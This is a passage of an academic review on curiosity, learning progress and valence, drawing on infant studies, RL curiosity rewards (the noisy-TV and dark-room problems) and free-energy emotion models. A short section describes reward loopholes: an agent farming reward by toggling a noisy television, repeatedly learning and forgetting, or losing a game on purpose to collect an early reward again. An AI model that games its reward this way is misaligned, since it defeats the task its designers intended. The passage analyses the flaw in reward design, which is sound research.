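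So changes in accuracy help to predict what most people choose. This doesn't mean that most people seek progress, because the weight on change can be negative. The average weight was only about 0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a standard deviation of more than 0.6, so many participants must have tended to avoid families where their accuracy was changing.

Among participants whose choices depended mainly on change in accuracy, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly sought low accuracy. The theory predicts this difference, but the causation could partly run the other way. Someone who sticks with the third family out of stubbornness and finally works out its rule will show rising accuracy on the family she keeps choosing. When the model is fitted to her choices, they will look like a preference for progress.

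Ten and colleagues also used the absolute value of the change, so a rise from 50% to 80% counts the same as a fall from 80% to 50%. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) recommend this in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, based on results in machine learning. A fall may mean that the learner is forgetting and needs more practice. But with absolute values, luck can look like progress. On the random family, chance alone would produce an average change of about 14 percentage points within a stretch of 15 guesses. The absolute value causes a worse problem for a theory of valence, because it would imply that someone steadily losing a skill feels as good as someone acquiring it.

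Infants can't describe their interests, so researchers measure how long they look. Poli, Serino and colleagues (2020), in *Infants tailor their attention to maximize learning*, compared infants' looking with the calculations of an ideal learner. In the task, as De Boer, Poli and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity*, eight-month-olds saw a shape in the middle of a screen and then again in one of four places. In each sequence of up to 15 trials, it reappeared in one favoured place 100%, 80% or 60% of the time. If the infant looked away for more than a second, the sequence ended and another began, up to 16 in total.

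The ideal learner starts by giving each place a probability of 25%. After the shape appears in the top left, the learner might give that place 40% and the others 20% each. The size of this shift is the information gain, here about 0.08 bits. Infants looked longer on trials with more information gain, and they tended to look away when they had little left to learn from a sequence. Information gain predicted their looking better than surprise or predictability did.

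Information gain, like the absolute change in accuracy, measures how much a learner's beliefs change, regardless of whether its predictions get better or worse. Suppose the shape next appears in the top right. By the same rule, the learner would now give the two top places 33% each and the bottom two 17% each, for a gain of about 0.07 bits. If the shape had returned to the top left, the gain would have been only about 0.03 bits, although the learner would have become more confident about where to look. The experimenters calculate information gain themselves, and the infants' looking suggests that they are sensitive to something like it but doesn't show that they compute it.

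In *The Goldilocks Effect*, Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012) had offered the simpler explanation that infants prefer a medium level of complexity. In their two experiments, 7- and 8-month-olds were most likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising. The two explanations often predict the same behaviour, because events of medium complexity tend to have the most left to learn. The results with the moving shape favour the learning explanation, since information gain predicted looking even when the analysis included surprise and predictability.

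De Boer and colleagues added 40 infants to the original 50 and tested the intelligence of those they could follow up at age three and a half. Among the 60 children in the final sample, those whose looking as infants had depended more on information gain tended to have higher IQs.

Related studies found a role for learning progress at other ages. *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) found that 102 four-year-olds playing a touchscreen game about hiding characters preferred characters that were more novel and offered more learning progress. *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues) found that people freely exploring environments were more likely to stay where they were making more progress.

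### Interest and pleasure

These experiments mainly measured choice and attention. Ten and colleagues asked participants to rate the monster families, but the ratings they discuss concern interest, progress and time spent, not pleasure. Participants without an assigned goal reported more interest in the families they had spent more time on. That supports a link between choice and interest, but people can be interested in things they don't enjoy, such as a crossword clue that irritates them.

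Many researchers make only the narrower claim. *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* describes the learning-progress account as a view about what triggers curiosity. Curiosity can be uncomfortable, and the psychologist George Loewenstein regarded it as a kind of deprivation that arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based Mutual Information* cites this theory alongside evidence that the prospect of new knowledge activates dopamine circuits in much the same way as basic rewards do. Such activity may show that people want the knowledge, but it is weaker evidence that they enjoy waiting for it, or even getting it.

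Schmidhuber proposed a more direct test in 2008, in which people would try to predict sequences with a hidden pattern and rate how rewarding it felt as they improved. His theory predicts the highest ratings when predictions improve fastest, and no reward once they are perfect or have stopped improving. But participants could take "rewarding" to mean interesting, so they would have to rate interest and pleasantness separately. Interest might well peak while the sequence is still confusing, and pleasure when the pattern becomes clear. Experiments on music and insight have come closer to measuring pleasure.

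### Choosing goals for a language-model agent

Engineers can use learning progress without settling whether it feels like anything, because they only need it to select useful practice. Selecting practice has become a pressing problem for agents built on language models, which can take on any goal that someone can put into words. That is far too many goals to practise or even to test regularly. In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train such an agent in a text-based world called Little-Zoo, and had it estimate its own progress.

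The estimator is a separately trained version of the agent's own language model. It reads a goal and predicts the probability that the agent will achieve it. Gaven and colleagues train it on the agent's recent successes and failures, and they keep older versions so that the system can compare its present estimate with a past one:

learning progress on a goal = |estimated success now − estimated success earlier|

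The system then chooses goals in proportion to this number, with some random choices mixed in. If its estimate has risen from 0.3 to 0.5 on one goal and fallen from 0.7 to 0.5 on another, both have a learning progress of 0.2 and it will choose them equally often. A goal whose estimate has stayed at 0.9 will come up only through the random choices.

Oudeyer and colleagues' robot had to divide its experience into regions, whereas this estimator uses similarities in meaning between goals. When the agent succeeds at one goal, the estimates for similar goals can rise too, including goals it has never tried. Gaven and colleagues report that their agent mastered every goal in Little-Zoo, while earlier methods failed unless experts had sorted the goals into groups.

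It would be a stretch to call learning progress this agent's pleasure, even in a purely functional sense. The reward that trains the agent to act is 1 for achieving a goal and 0 for failing. Only a separate goal selector uses learning progress, to choose what the agent should practise next, much as a coach might choose drills from a player's records. The system as a whole represents and uses its learning progress, but the design doesn't require the part that acts to represent it.

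## Noisy televisions and dark rooms

An agent rewarded for prediction error can watch random noise forever, a flaw researchers now call the noisy-television problem. If the agent is instead rewarded for minimizing error, it should find a dark, silent room and stay there.

Few people enjoy television static or an empty cellar for long. This counts against theories in which prediction error itself feels good, since static keeps error high, and against theories in which the absence of error feels good, since an empty cellar keeps it low. A theory that ties valence to the rate at which error falls seems to do better, because error doesn't keep falling in either case.

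### The television in the maze

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested the thought experiment in practice. They put an agent in a virtual maze of nine rooms, as far as possible from a goal that gave a reward of 1. With no other reward, the agent never found the goal. They then added a curiosity reward equal to the squared error of a network that predicted features of what the agent would see next. With this added reward, the agent typically learned to reach the goal every time.

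Burda and colleagues next added a television to the maze, along with an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, although some agents learned to reach the goal reliably with enough training. They point out that an agent that is itself the source of randomness can reward itself without making any progress, in this case by repeatedly changing the channel to produce more prediction error.

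Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that for an ideal learner

average surprise = average information gain + irreducible noise

Suppose each button press switches the television to one of eight equally likely channels. An agent that already knows these odds still gets 3 bits of surprise from every press, but learns nothing that helps it predict the next one. A door that is equally likely to be locked or unlocked gives 1 bit of surprise the first time the agent tries it, and none after that, because the agent has learned which it is. An agent that maximises surprise will therefore choose the television over the door.

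The noise can also come from the agent's limited view. Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi (2026), in *Gradient-Momentum Coupling*, tested agents that could see only a small area in front of them and had to cross a chain of rooms. When such an agent turns, it can't predict what will come into view, because that area wasn't in its last observation. Agents rewarded for prediction error turned more and moved forward less than agents given the reward that Blad and colleagues designed. The prediction-error reward still helped in mazes of three and four rooms, but with six rooms it was hardly better than no curiosity reward.

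How much the problem matters depends on the environment. Burda and colleagues didn't notice it in the video games they tested, so they had to build the television. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 intrinsic rewards and found that plain prediction error did very well in Craftax, a game about gathering materials and making tools.

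### A question with a fixed answer

Later in 2018, Burda, Edwards and colleagues, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, tried to remove the noise by changing what the agent has to predict. Their method uses two neural networks, a target and a predictor. The target, whose settings are random and never change, turns each image the agent sees into a list of numbers. The predictor learns to produce the same numbers from the same image, training only on images the agent has already seen. The agent's reward is the predictor's squared error.

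The numbers are meaningless, but they are always the same for a given image. The error is small for familiar images and large for new ones, so the reward measures novelty. A coin toss keeps surprising an agent that has to predict how it will land, but here the agent only has to match the target's numbers for a picture of heads or tails, and it soon learns both.

The method worked well on Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards are hundreds of steps apart. Without reward from the game, the agent consistently found more than half of the rooms. With the game's rewards added, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level.

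But this fixes the television only if it has a limited number of channels. Static produces a new image at every moment, and the predictor can't become familiar with all of them. Vin Bhaskara and Haicheng Wang showed this in a simple grid world, which they describe in *Curiosity-Critic* (2026). It has 900 cells, each with a pattern of 200 pixels. In half the cells the pattern is fixed, and in the other half it changes at random on every visit. As the agent moves around, a model learns to predict the pattern in each cell. Bhaskara and Wang gave agents different rewards and measured the model's error on the fixed cells after 35,000 steps:

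| The agent's reward | Final error on the fixed cells |
|---|---|
| None (random wandering) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the patterns | 6.84 |
| Random network distillation, applied to the agent's position | 2.22 |
| Fall in error after one update of the model | 2.94 |
| Error minus an estimate of the irreducible error | 1.86 |

Random network distillation failed almost as badly as prediction error when it used the patterns, but did well when it used only the agent's position, which has no noise. The last row is Bhaskara and Wang's own method. A second network estimates how much error will remain in each cell once the model has learned all it can, and the agent's reward is only the error above that estimate. This rewards the amount of progress still available rather than the speed of progress. The grid is very easy to explore at random, so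 the comparison with random wandering would probably look different in a large maze.

### Rewarding progress under noise

Burda and colleagues knew that rewarding improvement might solve the problem, but thought it was too expensive to compute on a large scale. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, found a cheaper way. Their agent has a network that predicts what it will see next, and a second network that learns how large an error the previous version of the first would typically have made. The reward is

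reward = typical error of the previous version − error of the current version

where both errors are on a logarithmic scale. On static, both versions are about equally wrong, so the reward averages roughly zero.

The first test of the method used images of handwritten digits. One image always led to the same next image, while another led to a random digit. The reward for both fell to zero after about 150 steps. A rival method, which estimates the noise and subtracts it, took about 400 steps and favoured the random image until then. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) introduced this rival method and reported that a noisy television had almost no effect on it in a maze of six rooms.

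Hou and colleagues then ran their agent in a three-dimensional maze with 2,176 places to visit. It visited 1,434 of them when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing still brought up a random picture, more than any rival both times. Without noise, a rival did best, with 1,276. The pattern was clearer in a task of driving a car up a hill. Without noise, the agent covered 77% of the possible combinations of position and speed, and four rivals covered more, up to 91%. With noise, it covered 67%, while the best rival fell to 61%. That lead is small for an experiment with five runs per method, in which the agent's own results varied by about 15 points. The results best support the conclusion that noise does less damage to an agent that monitors its progress, which lost only 12% of its coverage while the rivals lost between 33% and 86%.

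### Why not stay in a dark room?

Active inference has the opposite problem. On this theory, an agent values the states it expects, and *The feeling of grip* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld, 2017) explains why this seems to imply that the agent should prefer an empty, dark room. Nothing changes there, so once the agent has a good model of the room, it can predict each moment with a probability *p* close to 1. Its surprise, −ln *p*, is then close to 0, the lowest possible value.

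The neuroscientist Karl Friston, who developed active inference, replied in 2012 with Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark. According to Kiverstein and colleagues, the reply was that living creatures expect to be warm, well fed and healthy. In a dark room they would eventually become dehydrated and low on blood sugar, which are very surprising states for a body. The room removes errors from the eyes and ears, but errors from the stomach soon replace them. This would explain why people sleep in dark rooms but leave them to eat.

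The philosopher Colin Klein asks why a hungry creature wouldn't just stop expecting to eat, since that would remove the error more easily than finding food. Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024), in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, answer that some expectations have a privileged status, which makes them hard to give up. The human body has to stay at around 37°C, for example, so the brain treats any departure from that temperature as a highly reliable error and acts to correct it.

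So the reply works for hunger and cold, but less well for a warm dark room with a full fridge, which most people would still want to leave. A defender could add that people also expect to move about, meet friends and see new things. In 2020, Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone objected that this makes the theory too flexible. If someone goes dancing, we can say that she expected to dance, and if she stays at home with the curtains drawn, we can say that she expected that. The same worry applies to more than dark rooms. A defender can measure the expectation of a stable body temperature before predicting what anyone will do, but it is much harder to do that for an expectation of adventure. Kiverstein and colleagues accept that bodily needs can't explain why some people risk their lives for a thrill, and they extend the privileged status to skills and to habits, which we can at least observe in advance.

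Two groups replied to Sun and Firestone. Anil Seth and colleagues appealed to curiosity. In recent versions of active inference, an agent chooses actions by the free energy it expects in future, which gives it a reason to reduce its uncertainty now. A mouse that doesn't know where the food and the dangers are in a maze should explore, even though exploring will surprise it. This is a better answer than an expectation of adventure, because we can calculate how much a mouse stands to learn from each path. But it implies that a mouse with plenty of food and nothing left to learn would have no reason to leave its hole. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark put more emphasis on optimism, the idea that creatures expect to do well and act to make that happen. This explains ambition, but it seems more vulnerable to Sun and Firestone's objection unless we can tell independently what a creature is optimistic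 about.

Kiverstein and colleagues had already raised a different complaint in 2017, that even if active inference explains why an agent explores, it doesn't explain why exploring feels good. They proposed that people are sensitive to how fast they reduce error, and that this sensitivity makes them curious and playful.

### What happens when the rewards add up

Whether the rate really gets an agent out of the dark room depends on how we count it. Let E₀ be the agent's error at the start and Eₜ its error after step t, and let the reward for each step be the fall in error. Over T steps the agent earns

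(E₀ − E₁) + (E₁ − E₂) + … + (E_{T−1} − E_T) = E₀ − E_T

Every error between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these errors cancel. The total of this telescoping sum depends only on the agent's first and last errors. The agent therefore gains nothing by raising its error in order to lower it again, because the displeasure and the relief are equal.

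This protection disappears if reductions count and increases cost nothing. Suppose an agent lowers its error from 10 to 4, turns on a noisy television that raises it to 10, and turns it off again:

| Step | Error before | Error after | Reward if increases count | Reward if only reductions count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | +6 | +6 |
| 2 | 4 | 10 | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 | +6 | +6 |
| Total | | | 6 | 12 |

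If the agent had stopped after the first step, it would have received 6 under either rule. Under the second rule, each further cycle adds another 6, so the best plan is to press the remote control forever. Absolute values make this worse, because the same three steps would then yield 18. A system that selects goals by absolute learning progress, as Gaven and colleagues' does, could keep returning to a goal that its agent repeatedly learns and forgets. Burda and colleagues describe a similar loop with ordinary game rewards. If an agent's rewards carry over when the game restarts, it can collect an easy reward near the beginning, lose on purpose, and do it again.

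Penalizing increases in error closes this loophole but brings back the dark-room problem. The total reward, E₀ − E_T, is highest when the final error is zero, which an agent can achieve by staying in a dark room. Suppose an agent with an error of 0 leaves the room for a juggling lesson. Its error jumps to 10, falls to 4 during the lesson, and returns to 0 when the agent gets home. The rewards are −10, +6 and +4, which sum to zero. Discounting later rewards makes the trip worse than staying in the room, because the penalty comes first.

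Learning progress avoids this by comparing errors only within the same activity. Oudeyer and colleagues' robot would not count the jump from 0 to 10 as a loss, because the dark room and the lesson are different activities. It would count only the fall from 10 to 4 during the lesson, which earns 6, so it has a reason to leave the dark room. The sum now telescopes within each activity, so the robot can earn the reducible error in juggling only once and then has to find something new to learn. Static has no reducible error, so watching it earns nothing on average.

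Bhaskara and Wang derive a related sum over everything an agent has visited. Each visit contributes the model's error at the time minus its error on the same thing at the end of training. Neither a dark room nor static contributes much, but an agent could still gain by forgetting. If the model's error on a pattern starts at 10, falls to 4 with learning, returns to 10 with forgetting and ends at 4 after relearning, two visits made when the error is 10 contribute 12 in total. Without the forgetting, the second visit would have contributed nothing.

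The telescoping sum is also awkward for theories that define valence as the rate at which error falls. Suppose someone becomes ill on Monday, recovers by Friday, and ends the week with the same error as before. Her valence over the week sums to zero, however severe the illness was, yet most people would say she had a bad week. A defender could reply that the theory covers only how she feels at each moment, not how to add moments together. Carver and Scheier's model gives a more plausible total. It subtracts the expected progress at every step, so a week without net progress comes out negative. But the total would be the same for a week in which she was healthy and merely got nothing done.

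### When the measure of progress is wrong

An agent has to estimate its progress, usually from errors that depend partly on chance. In Bhaskara and Wang's grid, an agent rewarded for the fall in error after one update ended with a worse model than an agent that moved at random. They attribute this to the unreliability of a single comparison. There is also a systematic problem, which a fair coin illustrates.

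Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 50% and the coin lands heads. The model raises its estimate to 55%. Its surprise at that toss was 1 bit before the update and would be about 0.86 bits after it, so it seems to have made 0.14 bits of progress. Then the coin lands tails and the model goes back to 50%. Its surprise at the second toss falls from about 1.15 bits to 1, which looks like another 0.15 bits of progress. The model is back where it started but has been rewarded twice. The rewards don't cancel out because each one measures the error on a different toss and leaves out the fact that a better prediction of heads is also a worse prediction of tails.

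An agent can reduce the effect of chance on its estimate of progress by averaging over many observations or by comparing its model with an older version of itself. *Learning to See through Action* (2026), a paper on curiosity in robots, describes a method that uses a slowly updated copy of the model as the older version. However, such an agent is slower to detect that progress has begun or stopped.

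Even an accurate record of errors can give a misleading picture of progress. Blad and colleagues point out that a network's error can stay level for a long time before it suddenly drops, and that it sometimes rises before the network improves. A pianist who changes her fingering may likewise play worse for a week and then better than before. Blad and colleagues instead look for changes in the network's parameters that continue in the same direction, since changes caused by noise tend to go in different directions and cancel out. Their agent could still cross six rooms when an agent rewarded for prediction error mostly could not. But a network can also change steadily while it memorises useless facts, so steady change is also only a proxy for progress.

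Elmoznino and colleagues show that part of the difficulty is one of principle. They studied models that learn from data in their input without retraining, and asked whether the models' predictions alone could be used to measure how much an observation had taught them. Improvement in later predictions is an imperfect measure, because seeing where a ball is now helps to predict where it will be in a second, even for someone who has nothing left to learn about how balls move. The researchers prove that, in general, no reward built from a finite number of such predictions always equals the true information gain on average. When outcomes don't depend on the current state of the world, as in many simple experiments, their measure does approach the true information gain as observations accumulate.

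If valence depends on a signal that the brain represents and uses, it depends on the brain's estimate of progress, even when that estimate is wrong. A gambler who writes down every number at a roulette table may feel that he is getting closer to finding a pattern. On a rate theory, his pleasure would be real even though there is no pattern to find.

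## Joffily and Coricelli's agent: valence as falling free energy

A false sense of progress does more harm if it also affects how a person learns. Joffily and Coricelli built an artificial agent whose valence affects its learning. The agent relies more on its existing beliefs when its free energy falls and gives more weight to new evidence when its free energy rises. Joffily and Coricelli also derive hope, fear and four other emotions from how free energy changes over time.

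### Six emotions from one curve

If F(t) is the agent's free energy at time t, its valence is

valence(t) = −F′(t)

where F′(t) is the rate at which free energy is changing. If free energy drops from 6 to 5 in one step, valence is +1, and if it then rises from 5 to 7, valence is −2.

An agent can have several valences at once, because each level of its generative model has its own free energy. The lowest level deals with sensations, and higher levels deal with more abstract matters such as safety and friendship. Joffily and Coricelli use this to explain pleasant surprises. Suppose an old friend who moved away years ago turns up at your door. You expected her to be far away, so free energy rises at the lower levels, which deal with physical events. But you also expect, more generally, to be close to people you love, and her visit fulfils that expectation. On their account, the visit is unpleasant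 at the lower levels and pleasant at the higher ones, and people usually don't tell the two apart.

Some evidence supports the unpleasant part. Van de Cruys cites studies in which people and monkeys at first reacted negatively, if briefly, to a surprise, even though the monkeys' surprise was a better offer than they expected. But almost any event makes free energy rise at one level and fall at another, so a defender of the theory can attribute the feeling to whichever level fits. Joffily and Coricelli reply that researchers should specify a generative model first and then test what the theory predicts for it. They suspect that felt valence depends mostly on the higher levels, but say that experiments still have to settle this.

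Joffily and Coricelli also use the second derivative, F″, to tell apart emotions with the same valence. They look at whether the rise or fall in free energy is speeding up or slowing down. When free energy falls faster and faster, the agent hopes to reach an even lower level soon. When the fall slows, the agent is happy with the level it has reached. Likewise, a rise that speeds up is fear, and a rise that slows down is unhappiness. Relief comes when a rise turns into a fall, and disappointment when a fall turns into a rise. Philosophers and psychologists have usually distinguished hope from happiness by how certain a person is. For example, Lucia, who is waiting for a train, is happy if she knows it is on time, and hopeful if she wants it to be on time but isn't sure.

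| Free energy | Change (F′) | Change in F′ (F″) | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | – | – |
| 5 | −1 | – | positive, but too early to classify |
| 3 | −2 | −1 | hope |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | happiness |
| 3 | +1 | +2 | disappointment |
| 5 | +2 | +1 | fear |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | unhappiness |
| 5 | −1 | −2 | relief |

This implies that an agent can't go from fear to happiness without some relief, or from happiness to fear without some disappointment. That seems right in many cases, such as when a patient is waiting for test results.

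More strangely, the table implies that the agent feels better when it is hopeful (valence +2) than when it is happy (+1). If its free energy fell faster and faster, it would always be hopeful and never happy. If its free energy fell steadily from 6 to 5, 4 and 3, its valence would be positive but none of the six names would apply. People can also hope to recover while their illness is getting worse. The formula would classify this as fear or unhappiness, unless their hope belongs to a different level of the model. Joffily and Coricelli call their labels tentative, and the definition of valence doesn't depend on them.

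### Learning faster when predictions fail

A commuter whose bus has been on time for years should barely change her expectations after one late bus. But if the company has just changed its timetable, she should rely more on this week's arrival times than on last year's. Her learning rate, which is how far one new observation moves her belief, should be higher when the world is changing.

She could try to estimate directly how changeable the buses are. Joffily and Coricelli propose valence as a simpler guide. Rising free energy means that her predictions are getting worse, which may be because the world has changed. Their agent therefore adjusts its uncertainty about its beliefs:

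adjusted uncertainty = uncertainty × e^(λF′ − τ)

Here λ is the agent's sensitivity to valence, and τ is its mood. A negative mood raises the agent's uncertainty at every step, whatever has just happened. The more uncertain the agent is, the more it learns from the next observation.

With a sensitivity of 0.8 and a mood of −0.13, the agent multiplies its uncertainty by about 2.5 if free energy has just risen by 1, and by about 0.5 if it has just fallen by 1. If the agent gives a slot machine a 50% chance of paying out, with an uncertainty of 0.5, and then wins, the win would move its estimate to about 62% after the rise in free energy, but to only 53% after the fall.

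*Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion* (2024) attributes the opposite rule to the 2013 paper, with positive valence raising the learning rate. That version has some merit, since an agent whose recent changes to its beliefs have improved its predictions might reasonably make bigger changes. Joffily and Coricelli compare their rule to optimization methods that take smaller steps after a failed one, although their own agent learns faster after a failure.

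The better response depends on why the predictions failed. If someone has reset the slot machine, the agent should learn quickly from the latest results. If it has just had an unlikely run of losses on a machine that hasn't changed, learning quickly will make its estimate worse. The agent can't tell from a single rise in free energy which of these has happened.

### 320 plays on a slot machine

Joffily and Coricelli tested the rule on a simulated slot machine that paid either $1 or nothing. For the first 100 plays, the chance of a win was 50%. For the next 120, it switched between 90% and 10% every 20 plays. The last 100 plays repeated the first 100 outcomes in the same order.

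Joffily and Coricelli compared their agent with one, based on a design by Mathys and colleagues, that explicitly estimates volatility, or how quickly the machine's odds are changing. Neither agent had advance information about when the odds would switch.

With sensitivity and mood both set to zero, the valence agent became more and more certain that the chance of a win was about 50%, which was correct in the first and last stages but useless in the middle one. With a mood of −0.13 and no sensitivity to valence, its estimates followed the changes about as well as those of the agent that modelled volatility. Adding a sensitivity of 0.8 made it follow the switches faster. Its uncertainty fluctuated much more in the middle stage, then settled again in the last one. The agent that modelled volatility was less stable in the last stage than in the first, even though the outcomes in the two stages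 were identical.

So a signal like valence can help an agent decide how fast to learn. The valence agent also used a simpler model than the other agent, with two hidden states and two fixed parameters instead of three of each. The valence agent doesn't estimate its own valence the way it estimates the odds, but the change in its free energy directly alters how it learns.

The comparison doesn't show that valence is the better method in general. A constant negative mood, which doesn't react to anything, was enough to make the agent responsive. Joffily and Coricelli also chose both parameters by hand, and they point out that a mood far below zero would prevent the agent from distinguishing stable periods from volatile ones. The other agent's instability also depended on its parameter settings.

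They then ran 100 new simulations with a sensitivity of 0.4 and the same mood, to see how uncertain the agent was after each class of emotion:

| Average uncertainty after | Stable stages | Volatile stage |
|---|---|---|
| Hope or fear | 0.68 | 1.07 |
| Happiness or unhappiness | 0.58 | 0.69 |

Joffily and Coricelli take this as agreement with the traditional view that hope and fear involve more uncertainty, a view they had not built into their definitions. But they measured uncertainty after the agent had applied the valence rule, and the rule itself may produce some of the difference. Hope and fear occur when changes in free energy are getting bigger. With a sensitivity of 0.4 and ignoring mood, a rise of 2 multiplies uncertainty by 2.23 and a fall of 2 multiplies it by 0.45, for an average of 1.34. For changes of 1, the average is 1.08. The table also combines hope with fear. The rule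 reduces uncertainty when free energy falls, and most when it falls fast, so the high average may come mainly from fear.

Joffily and Coricelli did not fit the model to any human data. They suggest estimating people's free energy during a task and comparing its rate of change with the feelings people report. They also predict that each level of volatility has a best mood for tracking it. People below that mood should do better after something cheers them up, and people above it should do better after something brings them down. Depressed and manic patients should do worst.

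### Faster or slower than expected

In the 2013 model any fall in free energy feels good. Van de Cruys and Kiverstein and colleagues think that what matters is whether error falls faster or slower than a person expects. They describe this in words, but in the notation used so far it would be

valence(t) = −F′(t) − r*

where r* is the expected rate. This is Carver and Scheier's formula with free energy, or prediction error, in place of the distance to a goal.

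The expected rate explains why progress can be frustrating. Kiverstein and colleagues give the example of someone on crutches with a broken leg. She still gets where she wants to go, but much more slowly than she is used to. If her error falls by 1 a minute and she expects it to fall by 3, her valence is −2, whereas under the original definition it would be +1. Someone who finds it unexpectedly easy to chat with a stranger in a second language should feel good, because her error falls faster than she expected.

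The two theories can disagree about whether a feeling is good or bad. Suppose people expect the most recent rate to continue. In the first table, free energy falls by 2 and then by 1. Joffily and Coricelli call the second step happiness, but the relative theory gives it a valence of −1 because the expected fall was 2. Later, free energy rises by 2 and then by 1. Joffily and Coricelli call this second step unhappiness, but the relative theory gives it a valence of +1 because the expected rise was 2. A patient who hears that her disease is progressing more slowly than her doctors feared may well feel better, as the relative theory predicts, but it would be odd to say that she feels good overall.

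Van de Cruys allows for both. The plain rate may determine a continuous background feeling, while departures from the expected rate cause the shorter, more intense episodes we usually call emotions. The patient could then have a moment of relief during a generally bad week. Combining them is more realistic than using either formula alone, but to predict how she feels we would need to know how much each contributes.

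In the slot-machine simulation, worsening predictions make the agent learn faster from the same machine. In Kiverstein and colleagues' account, the bad feeling that comes with slow progress should instead make a person less confident in what she is doing and more willing to try something else. They imagine a beginner who signs up for a swimming lesson and ends up in a large class of good swimmers. Every exercise is too hard, the teacher has no time for her, and she feels like leaving. If she leaves and joins a beginners' class, her bad feeling will have been useful even though she learned nothing about swimming from it.

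They also disagree with the earlier papers about what has valence. They attribute it to opportunities for action, such as an apple that looks inviting until you bite into it and find it rotten. They tie the rate at which error falls to how a person's situation as a whole attracts or repels her.

### Why people play games they might lose

Deterding and colleagues apply the relative theory to video games. An older theory of achievement assumes that success is worth more when it is less likely. Without this assumption, people who play to feel competent should prefer games they are sure to win. With it, motivation is proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This product is 0.25 when the chances are even and 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%. The theory therefore explains why people like evenly matched opponents, but it doesn't fit two popular kinds of game.

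In Cookie Clicker, players can't fail. They click a big cookie to earn cookies, then spend them on upgrades that produce more cookies, even when players do nothing. In Dark Souls and similar games, players die over and over, often because an enemy attacks in a way they couldn't have foreseen.

Deterding and colleagues think that players of both kinds of game enjoy doing better than they expected. Many upgrades in Cookie Clicker make production grow exponentially, while people tend to expect it to grow by equal amounts. Suppose production doubles with each upgrade, from 10 cookies a second to 20, 40, 80 and 160. After seeing it go from 10 to 20, a player who expects equal increases would predict 30 and get 40, then predict 60 and get 80, then predict 120 and get 160. Production exceeds her predictions by 10, 20 and 40, so the game could remain exciting even if her skill doesn't improve.

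Players of Dark Souls expect slow progress, so repeated failure frustrates them less. They also improve in small ways as they fail, such as by learning when to dodge a particular attack. Petralito and colleagues, whose study Deterding and colleagues cite, found that learning and improvement best predicted players' positive feelings, although these moments often came with the death of their character. One player took six hours to beat a single enemy and said no feeling of satisfaction was better than seeing it fall. On the relative theory, the hours of failure lowered his expected rate of progress and made the win feel better.

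This explanation is plausible, but it depends on what players expect, and Deterding and colleagues report no new measurements of that. They also assume that expectations adapt in one game but not in another. A Super Mario player gets used to the flower that lets him shoot enemies, so picking it up stops feeling special, while a Cookie Clicker player must keep underestimating exponential growth through one upgrade after another. Both may be true, but the theory doesn't predict which player will adapt. Researchers could test the explanation by asking players to predict their progress before each upgrade or attempt, then comparing the size of the surprise with how good it felt.

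Deterding and colleagues accept that most other theories of learning progress explain these games about as well, and call for experiments that compare them.

### What sets the expected rate?

Van de Cruys suggests that people learn expected rates as they learn to predict anything else. In predictive processing, the brain already estimates how large its errors are likely to be, because it needs this to set their precision. But the expected size of an error is different from the expected speed of improvement, since someone who expects an error of 4 and keeps getting an error of 3 is doing better than expected even though her error isn't falling. Van de Cruys says it is unclear how far the brain could use such estimates to form expected rates, and that there is no direct neural evidence for the computations he proposes.

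If people learn the expected rate, it should catch up with their actual progress, as Carver and Scheier's reference rate does. Van de Cruys thinks this could help keep emotions within a certain range. But he also suggests that genes partly determine the expected rate, so some people may always expect too much. Both ideas are reasonable, but together they make the theory hard to test. If one person gets used to success and another is never satisfied by it, we can say that the first learned her expected rate and the second inherited his. A fair test would estimate each person's expected rate from one set of events and use it to predict their feelings about a different set.

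Mood raises another problem. In the slot-machine agent, mood is a constant, so no run of failures can lower it. Deterding and colleagues describe mood as a general expectation about progress, which becomes pessimistic when things repeatedly go worse than expected. But a pessimist's expectations are easy to exceed, so by the formula she should often be pleasantly surprised. Deterding and colleagues suggest that this is why games like Cookie Clicker may lift the mood of people with frustrating lives. Yet depressed people often take less pleasure in activities they used to enjoy. A defender could reply that depressed people dismiss their successes as flukes, but would then also have to explain how much weight people give to good results.

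Balduzzi (2026), in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, tries to do without a standard that the modeller chooses. He proposes that the reference point in theories of this kind is roughly death. On his account, an organism feels good when its internal signals move it away from the state in which it can no longer respond to anything, and bad when they move it towards that state. This gives a reason to count one direction as better, but it doesn't determine what speed is good enough. Balduzzi counts forecasts among the internal signals, so he can explain some effects of expectation, such as the relief a person feels when a threat fails to arrive. It is harder to see how he would explain the pleasure of playing Cookie Clicker, since gaining imaginary cookies doesn't move the player further from death.

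## Hesp and colleagues' simulated rat: valence as confidence in one's own plans

Joffily and Coricelli's agent uses valence to decide how fast to learn, whereas the simulated rat in Hesp, Smith and colleagues' *Deeply Felt Affect* (2021) uses it to decide how far to trust its own plans. The rat becomes more confident in its planning when events favour the plans it already thought best, and less confident when they favour plans it thought were worse.

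The rat therefore compares events with its own earlier judgement, so the model needs no separate expected rate of progress, although the modeller still has to specify the rat's preferences.

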